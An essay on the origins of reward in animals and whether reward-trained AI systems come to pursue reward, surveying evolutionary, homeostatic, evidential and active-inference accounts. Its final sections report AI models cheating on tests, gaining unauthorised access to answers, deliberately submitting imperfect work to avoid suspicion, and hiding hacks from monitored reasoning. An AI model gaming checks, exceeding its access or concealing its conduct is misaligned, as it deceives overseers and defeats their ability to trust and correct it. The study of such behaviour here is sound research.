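An engineer who builds a robot mouse can decide that cheese is worth 1 and everything else 0, but nobody decides this for a real mouse. Cheese provides a smell, a taste and some calories, but no reward value, so if it produces a reward signal, something inside the mouse must generate that signal from what the cheese provides. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox", because the usual diagrams of reinforcement learning show reward arriving from the environment through a separate channel, like the score in a video game.

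It is less of a paradox if we count the system that computes reward as part of the animal, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) do in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* But we still need to know how the animal came to have this system and what the system responds to. This matters for the constitutive claim because if an animal's reward function depends on goals it already has, then having those goals can't consist in maximising reward.

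### Rewards fixed by evolution

An animal's reward function may be innate, a view that the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls nativism in *Evidentialism about Reward*. On this view, a few things, such as rich food, sex and injury, trigger reward signals without any learning, and other things, such as a $20 note, acquire value by predicting them. Natural selection explains the list, since animals that found food rewarding left more descendants than those that didn't.

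One might then expect the best reward function to reward whatever increases fitness and nothing else. Singh and colleagues tested this in simulations. They define the optimal reward function, for a given kind of learner and a given range of environments, as the one that produces the highest fitness on average:

r* = the reward function r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from r during its life, and F is the fitness that results.

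In their first simulation, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating keeps the agent from being hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and an agent that has drunk has a 10 per cent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the most fitness:

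| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by an extra 0.04, although thirst does not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. But some reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agents drank far more than they needed to and didn't eat often enough.

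An agent can gain fitness by caring about something other than fitness because its life is short. An agent that gets reward only for eating gets nothing for its first drink, so it has to discover over many trips that water lets it eat. The learning method in these simulations would eventually find the best policy from such rewards, but the agent may waste much of its life first. Water is useful in every environment, so a penalty for thirst can give the agent that information from birth. The agent then only has to learn where the water is.

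The second simulation produced something like curiosity. The agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Something similar might explain why monkeys find information rewarding even when they can't use it.

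These agents had no reward for fitness itself, so they are another example of how selection for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another. But Singh and colleagues found the best reward functions by trying every one on a list, which natural selection cannot do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) used a more realistic procedure. Its agents inherited two numbers from a parent, with random mutations. One set the reward for eating and the other set the reward for moving. Eating raised an agent's energy and moving lowered it, and agents with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to reproduce.

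The reward for eating became positive, as one would expect. The reward for moving became slightly negative in some cases, which resembles fatigue, but in others it became strongly positive, even though this can make agents rush about and waste energy. When Kanagawa and Doya added poor or poisonous food, the rewards for these foods were also less stable than the reward for normal food. So even if evolution fixes an animal's reward function, we can't reliably work out what it is by asking what would be best for the animal.

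De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism, like hedonism, reduces science and love to mere means, here to innate reward signals. A nativist can reply that these signals only shaped what we want. But then nativism would explain how we learn and leave open what our goals are.

### The same meal, hungry and nearly full

Food is worth more to a hungry animal, so a fixed reward for food also can't be quite right. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's needs. Saying that animals seek reward is circular if reward is defined as whatever animals seek. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin start from the observable fact that living bodies keep their temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits.

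Each of these quantities has a set point, its ideal level. If h is the present level of a quantity and h* its set point, the animal's overall drive is

D = (sum of |h* − h|ⁿ over all the quantities)^(1/m)

where n and m control the shape of the curve. Reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

If D were simply the distance from the set point, a meal that supplied 2 units of energy would be worth 2 to any animal that was at least 2 units short. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose a curve that gets steeper further from the set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance. The same 2-unit meal then has these rewards:

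| Units short before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The third animal ends up 1 unit over its set point, which is as bad as being 1 unit under. The value of a meal also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal in the second row is also 4 units short of water, the meal reduces its drive only from about 18.4 to 16.0, so the meal is worth 2.3 instead of 8. This fits the fact that severe thirst makes food less appealing.

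Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to staying close to the set point. For any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

If γ is less than 1, the path with the most reward is therefore the one with the least drive. If γ is 1, the last term disappears and every path gives the same total reward. Suppose one animal starts 3 units short of its set point, eats until it is 1 unit short, and then eats until it reaches its set point. Its rewards are 8 and 1. Another starts 3 units short, fasts until it is 5 units short, and then eats until it reaches its set point. Its rewards are −16 and 25. Without discounting, both animals get a total of 9. With γ = 0.9, the first gets 8.9 and the second 6.5.

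Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This follows only if reward is a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive at each step, a course of behaviour with a total penalty of 1 would be better than one with a total of 25, even without discounting.

The theory explains well how animals act to prevent a need from arising. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In one experiment, a distinctive cue preceded a daily injection of alcohol, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A learner that gets a penalty for each fall in temperature can learn to warm up as soon as it notices the cue, whereas a thermostat that reacts only to a fall would not.

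Yet some experiments show that reward can't be the reduction of need itself. Thirsty birds learned to peck a key that brought water to their mouths. Other birds got the same amount through a tube into the stomach and did not learn to peck for it, although it reduced their need just as much. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste and texture how much an outcome will reduce drive, and computes reward from that estimate. This also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but has no calories. On this version of the theory, an animal can maximise its reward without getting the food its body needs.

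Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T divided by twice the size of the meal. A bonus of 4 on a 2-unit meal makes the animal eat as if its set point were 1 unit higher. This may be a fair description of what tasty food does to us, but the bonus doesn't come from any bodily need, so the theory no longer explains all of the reward. They accept that they can't yet explain social rewards or the reward of novelty either, since neither has a known set point.

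If the theory is right about food, maximising reward and keeping the body stable require the same behaviour, but reward is calculated from the body's set point. An animal can have a set point for blood sugar without wanting its blood sugar to be stable, so the theory can explain why some things are rewarding without assuming that the animal already has goals.

### Rewards from acquired goals

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of a set point to things that people learn to want, such as financial security or a career. As before, reward is the reduction in distance from where we want to be. A student who chose a career by planning to maximise reward would have to compare a huge number of possible futures. They think it more likely that she first decides to become a lawyer, which makes passing an exam rewarding, and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying instead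 of going out.

They support this with evidence that people work towards targets. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when there are plenty of customers. People will also finish a task they know will leave them worse off overall. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people ran virtual zoos and chose between offers of lions and elephants. Only the scarcer animal counted towards earnings, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. People tended to choose the animal they were short of, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how far each choice restored the balance.

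The choices in the zoo are weak evidence for a set point, because anyone who wanted as much money as possible would also have kept the numbers even. The brain activity is better evidence, since it did not depend on the total number of animals and so did not simply track earnings. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour has nothing to do with targets, such as buying shoes on impulse.

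*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) shows how varied acquired goals can be. It mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in his supermarket's car park. In the paper's experiment, people explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and made up single-player games to play there. Davidson and colleagues translated the 98 games into short computer programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. For example, it might give a point each time the player throws a ball from the rug into the bin and stays on the rug until the ball lands.

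These programs are reward functions that can refer to sequences of events as well as to the present state. They also share parts. Of the 126 kinds of expression in the programs, the five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People's knowledge of the world also shaped the games, since several involved stacking blocks but none involved stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invented new games by recombining and altering programs and keeping those that most resembled human ones. A hundred people who rated a selection could not tell the model's games from human ones when the two were of similar types, but found its more unusual games less human-like and less fun. This is good evidence that programs capture much of what people have in mind when they think of a game, but it does not show that people acquire their own goals this way.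 The participants who invented games did so because an experimenter asked them to, and people can invent a game without wanting to play it.

Molinaro and Collins (2023) observe in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that theories of learning often take goals as given. They review evidence that setting a goal changes which features of a situation we represent, which actions we consider and which outcomes reward us. If so, a theory that starts with states, actions and rewards leaves out how goals affect all three.

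De Font-Reaulx objects that the goal-based view leads to a regress. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Progress is rewarding for her because she has this goal, but we can ask how she came to have it.

1. Nothing rewards an agent unless it already has a goal.
2. An agent acquires all its goals by learning from reward.
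3. So an agent must have a goal before it can acquire its first one.

We have to give up one of the premises. If we give up the first, some rewards are innate, and a baby could acquire its first goals from them. The baby might come to want its mother's smile because smiles came with milk, and years later find new things rewarding because they made her smile. This is plausible, but it means goals don't explain all rewards.

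If we give up the second premise, people can acquire goals in other ways, such as by copying a friend or being persuaded by an argument. That is also plausible, and it is worse for the constitutive claim, because maximising reward would then explain neither what a goal is nor how we acquire one.

In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues suggest that people choose goals partly by how much progress they are making in learning to achieve them. This would explain why a child gives up a puzzle that is much too hard or has become too easy. But if learning progress is a reward that guides the choice of goals, it can't get its value from the goals we choose. It would have to be innate, like the reward for opening boxes in Singh and colleagues' simulation.

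De Font-Reaulx also doubts that a goal like proving the conjecture can play the same part in learning as the taste of sugar. Sugar produces a signal within a second, whereas the mathematician may work for ten years without a proof. Juechems and Summerfield could say that she gets reward whenever she comes closer. But she often can't tell whether she is closer, because a promising lemma may lead nowhere, so she could at most get reward for what looks like progress.

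### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal uses this gap between how things look and how they are. In standard reinforcement learning, reward corrects the agent's estimates of value and is also what those estimates are about. A signal that corrects the estimates has to be simple and innate, but what they are about has to be something worth living for, and De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in us does both. Reward signals correct our estimates, and they are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", that the mind tries to maximise.

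He compares this with seeing how far away a tree is. Signals from the retina help us estimate the distance, but our estimate is about the tree, not the retina, and we can correct it if we learn we are looking through binoculars. Likewise, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they haven't yet eaten it and received a new reward signal.

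In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of every step the agent might take. The agent never observes θ. After each step it gets an observation o, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on θ. The agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ ∝ probability of o if θ is true × old probability of θ

It chooses the action with the highest expected value, averaged over all the values that θ might have.

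Suppose a mouse finds a new kind of berry and treats it as equally likely that the berries' basic value is 1 (good) or 0 (bad). Good berries produce a strong reward signal 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent. If the mouse eats a berry and gets a strong signal, the probability that the berries are good rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73, and so does the mouse's estimate of their basic value. If the mouse knew that an electrode had produced the signal, its estimate would stay at 0.5, because that signal would be equally likely with good or bad berries. So an agent that treats reward signals as evidence of basic value has no reason to seek artificial ones.

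The agent's estimates converge on the true values if its model of how signals arise is correct and its evidence is not systematically misleading. A simpler agent can manage without Bayes' rule. It uses ordinary temporal-difference learning with the signal in place of the reward, and stores a separate value for each state. Its estimates will converge if the signals are right on average:

expected value of o = u, for every step

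Signals of 0.5, 1.4 and 1.1 from a berry worth 1 are consistent with this condition. But the condition fails if basic value depends on healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar. In that case, eating more cake will only reinforce the agent's mistake.

This simpler agent has the same learning rule, signals and behaviour as an ordinary agent that maximises its reward signal. If it fills itself with cake, we can say either that it has failed to maximise basic value or that it has succeeded in maximising reward, and nothing inside the agent seems to favour the first description. The two views differ only for agents that can discount a signal when they learn where it came from. People can do this at least sometimes, but it is much less clear that the rats that starved while stimulating their own brains could.

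The more obvious objection is that basic value is obscure. De Font-Reaulx answers that it is a functional quantity, a single number defined by what it does in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. In the same way, we can explain a mind that tries to maximise basic value without saying that such value exists.

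But we understand Kurt because we know what he thinks holiness involves, such as prayer and fasting. If we say that basic value is whatever regulates motivation, we describe what the mind's estimates do without saying what they estimate. The answer also fits badly with the convergence result, which assumes that θ has a true value. If nothing makes one value of θ the true one, the signals can't be right on average, and sugar can't be misleading evidence.

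De Font-Reaulx could say that evolution fixes the true value, because our reward signals evolved to track something. But if they track fitness, a couple who use contraception are misjudging what they are trying to maximise, which is hard to believe. If they track health, it is hard to see how the Goldbach conjecture could have much basic value. He could instead let θ depend on what a person would want after careful reflection. That seems better, but it brings goals back into the definition of basic value.

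He holds that every motivation aims to track expected basic value. This resembles hedonism with a different quantity in place of pleasure, but it need not have the same fault. All our beliefs arguably aim at truth, yet a belief that it is raining is about rain. Similarly, a mother's desire for her child to be happy could aim at basic value and still be about her child. Even so, evidentialism doesn't support identifying goals with the pursuit of reward signals, since it treats those signals only as evidence.

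### Accounts that do without basic reward

Keramati and Gutkin's drive can also be interpreted without reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy theory holds that organisms act to minimise surprise. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of organism in that state. If p is proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, then surprise equals drive plus a constant. If drive is the square of the distance from a body temperature of 37 degrees, being at 39 degrees is 4 units more surprising than being at 37, so an overheated animal that cools down by moving into the shade reduces its surprise.

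This approach is called active inference because the animal treats choosing an action much like inferring what is true. It predicts that it will be at 37 degrees and acts to make the prediction come true. Keramati and Gutkin regard the two theories as similar in spirit, but theirs requires the brain to compute a reward and learn from it, whereas Friston's does not need the notion of reward. Behaviour alone may not show which theory is right, because in Keramati and Gutkin's theory the reward for a change of state is exactly the fall in surprise.

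A well-known objection is that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders can reply that a mouse in an empty room soon gets hungry, and that starving is very surprising given how mice normally live. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it means that p is not a prediction in the ordinary sense, because a mouse with overwhelming evidence that it is about to starve must still "predict" that it will be well fed. That looks more like a preference than a belief, so the theory seems to rename the mouse's goals without explaining them.

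The reply also does not cover a dark room with plenty of food and water, since mice explore even when they have all they need. One could say that exploring is part of how mice normally live, so staying put would surprise them. But this is much like adding a reward for exploring, and we would need independent evidence for either.

Hamidi and Deacon object that each of these theories leaves something further to explain. Reinforcement learning takes reward as given, while homeostatic theories derive it from set points, which come from evolution. But evolution needs organisms that can already maintain and copy themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation has to end with the physics of systems that sustain themselves. Whether purpose begins with such systems is a separate question from where rewards come from.

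The chain they describe is less troubling than the regress of acquired goals. If an agent needs a goal to acquire its first goal, it can never acquire one. But natural selection does not need a goal to produce a mouse that likes sugar. We can explain why the mouse likes sugar without explaining the origin of life, just as we can explain why a house burned down without explaining where oxygen came from.

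Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that something like natural selection could happen within a single brain. In some models, patterns of neural activity are copied from one group of neurons to another with small changes, and the more successful ones spread. Hamidi and Deacon think these patterns could include reward functions, so a person might generate new ones during life. Selection could discard whatever failed to meet a minimum standard, and would not have to maximise anything. This would be another way out of the regress, since the brain would not need an existing goal to produce a new one at random. But it would still need a standard for what to keep, and they acknowledge that they have not shown how their proposed physical process would produce such selection in a brain.

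Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, keep reward but deny that it is enough. They argue that when an agent's current observations don't tell it everything it needs to know, it chooses the best route to a goal and also rearranges its surroundings so that it can act well in them. For example, a man with a poor memory writes an address in a notebook, and expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen more often than they need to, instead of rotating it in their heads.

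Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute such actions to a drive for coherence, a good fit between agent and environment. They argue that reward explains these actions badly, because the benefit of a tidy workspace comes later and is hard to trace back to the tidying. This makes the benefit hard to learn about, but reward could still motivate the tidying. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, opening empty boxes also benefited the agents much later, and an innate reward was enough to make them do it.

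To express coherence mathematically, Harutyunyan and colleagues give each feature of the environment, and each weight the agent puts on a feature, an angle as well as a size. Multiplying the two gives a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part:

real part = size of feature × size of weight × cos(difference in angle)

imaginary part = size of feature × size of weight × sin(difference in angle)

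If both sizes are 1 and the angles match, the real part is 1 and the imaginary part is 0. If the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part falls to 0.5 and the imaginary part rises to about 0.87. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the imaginary part as the agent's confusion. An agent can increase real value by getting more reward or by turning confusion into alignment. They have not yet turned this into an algorithm or tested it, so it is hard to say whether it would work.

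They say coherence must not become another reward to maximise. But the agent still tries to increase real value, and greater alignment increases that value, so coherence seems to be at least part of what the agent maximises. They also say their agents would not retreat to a dark room, because these agents gain value by resolving confusion rather than avoiding it. If the value comes from the act of resolving confusion, an agent has a reason to create confusion so that it can resolve it, for example by messing up a tidy kitchen and then cleaning it. If the value comes from being aligned, an agent that already fits its surroundings perfectly has no reason to leave them, so it might stay in a dark room.

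## Do AI systems trained by reward pursue reward?

Engineers choose an AI system's reward function and can calculate exactly how each reward changes the system, whereas nobody wrote down a real mouse's reward function. We can therefore check, step by step, whether training by reward has to produce something that wants reward, even though this knowledge isn't enough to determine what the system ends up wanting.

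### One step of training

Many AI systems learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of storing a value for each action. Suppose a robot mouse at a fork can go left or right. Its policy holds a score, θ, for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of left = e^θ(left) / (e^θ(left) + e^θ(right))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The mouse acts, a reward R arrives, and the training program changes both scores:

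new θ = old θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action taken, and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇, measures how much a small increase in each score would raise the logarithm of that probability. In this example, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the action taken and −0.5 for the other.

If the mouse goes left and both the reward and the step size are 1, the score for left rises to 0.5 and the score for right falls to −0.5. This raises the probability of going left to 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A second rewarded left turn would raise it to about 0.82. A reward of 0 on the first turn would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to about 0.27. Reward training for language models often works in much the same way, with billions of weights in place of two scores. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and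 the update makes similar answers more or less likely.

Reward appears in the second formula but not in the first. When the mouse comes back to the fork, its policy uses only the two scores, and the mouse would behave the same way if someone had typed them in. Butlin makes this point about neural networks in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. The reward changes the network's weights after the network has processed an input, so it doesn't affect how the network processed that input. The causal claim is therefore true of this mouse, although nothing in it represents reward.

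Other designs do represent reward. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes an algorithm called R-Max, which fills in two tables as it explores. One predicts the state that will follow each action, and the other predicts the reward in each state. R-Max looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action in the sequence with the highest predicted reward. A system can also receive past rewards as input. In a method called algorithm distillation, a network reads a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and can link a reward to what came before it when choosing its next action.

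A system can represent reward without wanting the reward signal. Suppose a button produces the signal without any cheese. Repeated pressing would be weak evidence that a machine wanted the signal, as it was with the rats that stimulated their own brains, because even the policy-gradient mouse would become more likely to press again after one accidental press. It would be better evidence if a machine pressed the button the first time because it knew what the button did, and gave up cheese to do so.

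### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not expect trained agents to pursue reward. His argument is about policy-gradient training, and his example is a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin.

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. Early in training, the robot's computations are about rubbish and bins, not about reward.
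3. So reward makes the robot better at spotting rubbish and more disposed to bin it.
4. By the time the robot understands that a person rewards it by pressing a button, it already cares about binning rubbish.
5. It can foresee that if it seized the button, its training would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. So it has a reason to leave the button alone.

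One objection is that well-known theorems show reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent explores enough. If they applied to people, each of us would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug that was rewarding enough. But people and robots never try most of what they could do.

Another objection is that training selects for reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that want fitness. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward.

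Turner also concludes that reward does not measure how good outcomes are. This is a fair description of reward's role in training. For example, Singh and colleagues' simulated agents learned to feed themselves better when thirst was penalised, although thirst did not itself reduce their fitness. But a designer can still choose rewards that match her preferences, so Turner's conclusion does not count against the design claim.

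The second step is weakest for language models. A robot that starts with random weights has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and cheating before it gets its first reward. It may therefore reason about the grader from the beginning, and if that reasoning leads to reward, training will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted that the original reply on this point overlooked what language models learn before they receive any reward, and that the question is empirical.

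### Why training might favour reward seeking anyway

Suppose a grader marks 100 programming tasks by running tests. In 95 tasks only a correct program passes, but in the other 5 the tests contain a mistake and only an incorrect program passes. A model that always writes correct programs scores 95, while one that always works out what the tests will accept, and writes that, scores 100. Because reward and correctness differ in those 5 tasks, Turner's reply about the red object no longer applies, and training favours the second model. The advantage is small, though, and disappears if the second model misjudges the tests in five or more tasks.

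However, seeking reward is a strategy that works for very different tasks. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues expect further training to make models more likely to discover it (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), observe that several theories about what AI systems will want are justified by the same argument, that an AI with the proposed motive would behave in ways that training rewards. One such motive is wanting reward. Another is an almost arbitrary long-term goal, since a model that wanted to fill the world with paperclips might behave well in training to be deployed. A collection of habits and smaller aims, each active in its own situations, could also earn high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward seeking is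 a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of several related goals, which might include wanting one's present behaviour to survive training.

So the selection argument gives us a reason to take reward seeking seriously, but it supports the rival motives for the same reason. High scores in training therefore don't show which of these motives a system has. This matters in practice because systems with different motives can behave identically in training but very differently afterwards, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains.

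A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, makes Turner's conclusion fail even for policy-gradient training. Suppose each episode puts the mouse in a new box with two doors, and the cheese stays behind the same door throughout the episode. If the mouse's inputs include its latest reward, training can produce a mouse that stays with a door after a reward and switches after a failure. Reward then guides what the trained mouse does from moment to moment. But the mouse may use reward only as evidence of where the cheese is, much as de Font-Reaulx thinks we use reward signals as evidence of something else.

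### Why reinforcement learning might produce goals at all

Turner and these critics disagree about what trained systems will want, but agree that training by reward can give a system aims of some kind. Butlin's 2022 paper explains why reward training might do this when other kinds of training do not.

His contrasting case is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning. For each training image, it gave every category a probability, received the correct label, and adjusted its weights to make that label more probable. Eventually an internal pattern caused it to answer "panda" because that pattern had occurred with pictures of pandas in training. This satisfies Dretske's conditions for action, which require that learning connect an inner indicator to a response. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything.

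Butlin points to two differences between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised feedback gives the correct answer, while a reward only indicates how well things went. A reinforcement learner's actions also affect the situations it will face, while AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next. To do well, the reinforcement learner has to find actions that may bring no immediate reward but make later rewards possible, such as walking to the feeder. On Butlin's account, a system is an agent with goals if its outputs result from a learning process that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

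The account has some surprising consequences. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is usually not an agent, because its choices don't change its situation. A program that plans a route on a map supplied by its programmer is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing. A robot remains an agent if engineers freeze its weights after training, since its past learning still explains what it does. But a second robot trained by supervised learning to copy the first is not an agent, even if the two always behave the same way.

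The verdict on the copy is hard to accept if we attribute goals in order to predict behaviour, because the same predictions work for both robots. It also matters in practice, because engineers often train small language models on the output of larger ones. A small model might then lack goals that the large one has, even though it pursues the same plans for what look like the same reasons. Butlin replies that instrumental value explains the copy's behaviour only through the origin of its training data. The robots' histories do differ in this way, but it is less clear that the robots differ in what they are trying to do.

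The verdict on slot machines fits badly with the devaluation experiments. A machine that learned which of two levers brings pellets, and stopped pressing it when pellets lost their value, would pass psychologists' main test for goal-directed action, even if pressing never changed its situation. Butlin wants to separate the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to hearts and image classifiers. He says he is not trying to capture the psychologists' sense of "goal-directed", or what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

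Butlin's account also doesn't determine whether a system's goal is reward or the thing it is rewarded for. It explains an agent's outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode. But if every reward came from finding cheese, we could explain the same outputs equally well by their contribution to finding cheese.

In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions in training do not affect their later inputs. Leading models now also go through reinforcement learning on long tasks where their actions affect their later inputs, such as when opening a file changes what the model reads next. They can therefore meet his conditions for agency.

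Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holding that we may reasonably say that systems act for reasons if they search ahead with a model of their environment. Such a system resembles the rat that combines a belief about a lever with a desire for pellets, because a change in the system's predictions alone can change what it does. But it is just as reasonable to say that the robot that works backwards from the cheese on its map, without scoring any routes, acts for a reason.

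### The corner and the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published two experiments that became standard examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. In one, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of each maze. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still tended to go to the corner. In the other, an agent learned to run and jump through a video-game level to a coin at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

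These agents were not pursuing reward, since they passed up what their designers had rewarded and had no other way to get the reward signal. They seem to have been pursuing proxies, things that had accompanied reward in training. The evidence for this is stronger for the mouse, because reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes a different series of turns each time. The other agent may have learned only to keep going right and avoid obstacles, which does not require a destination.

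Both networks were small and had learned only from the game. Their behaviour supports Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it, but it couldn't show what a system with a concept of reward would do.

### A language model looks for the exit

Language models can pursue goals stated in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with walls at six densities, and the main test had 3,000 runs. Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the best possible one.

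The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. This may only mean that those grids were harder, because a system can have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Arghal and colleagues therefore also tested changes that don't affect difficulty, by reflecting and rotating the grids and swapping the start with the goal. They found no significant differences in performance, so the model wasn't simply heading for the same corner each time.

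They then added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them passed a useless key. If the key did not affect its choice, the model should have taken that path about half the time, but it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in an identical grid without a key.

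The experiment shows that the model pursued the goal it was given and was also somewhat attracted to a proxy, the keys. Keys usually matter in games and stories, so the model may have learned to treat them as worth having. The experiment doesn't show that the model pursued reward, because its goal came from the prompt and the researchers did not reward its moves.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small decoders on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and its goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Its activity carried more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. Such maps could help researchers tell whether a model that steps away from a goal has the goal's location wrong or is not pursuing it. However, decoding a map does not prove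 that the model uses it to choose its moves. To test that, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the model changed direction.

### Cheating on the test

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by altering the tests that a program has to pass. This behaviour doesn't prove that a model pursues reward. The model's goal may be to make the tests pass, which is a proxy, or it may be repeating tricks that worked in training.

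Højmark and colleagues review recent cases, including one from the evaluation group METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model hid code in its early submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. This shows that the model was trying to pass the tests rather than do the task they were meant to measure, but it doesn't show that the model wanted a reward signal, since an evaluation before release doesn't have to produce one.

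Anthropic's Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only wanted the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution. A model that wanted reward might submit an imperfect one if it expected a penalty for getting caught, but so might a model that wanted to avoid trouble for some other reason.

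Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that rewarding hacks also made models misbehave more on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, changes the training instructions to permit the hack. The rewarded behaviour can be the same with or without these instructions, yet the model generalises differently, so the rewards alone don't determine what a model learns to aim at.

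*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed about as frequent as before.

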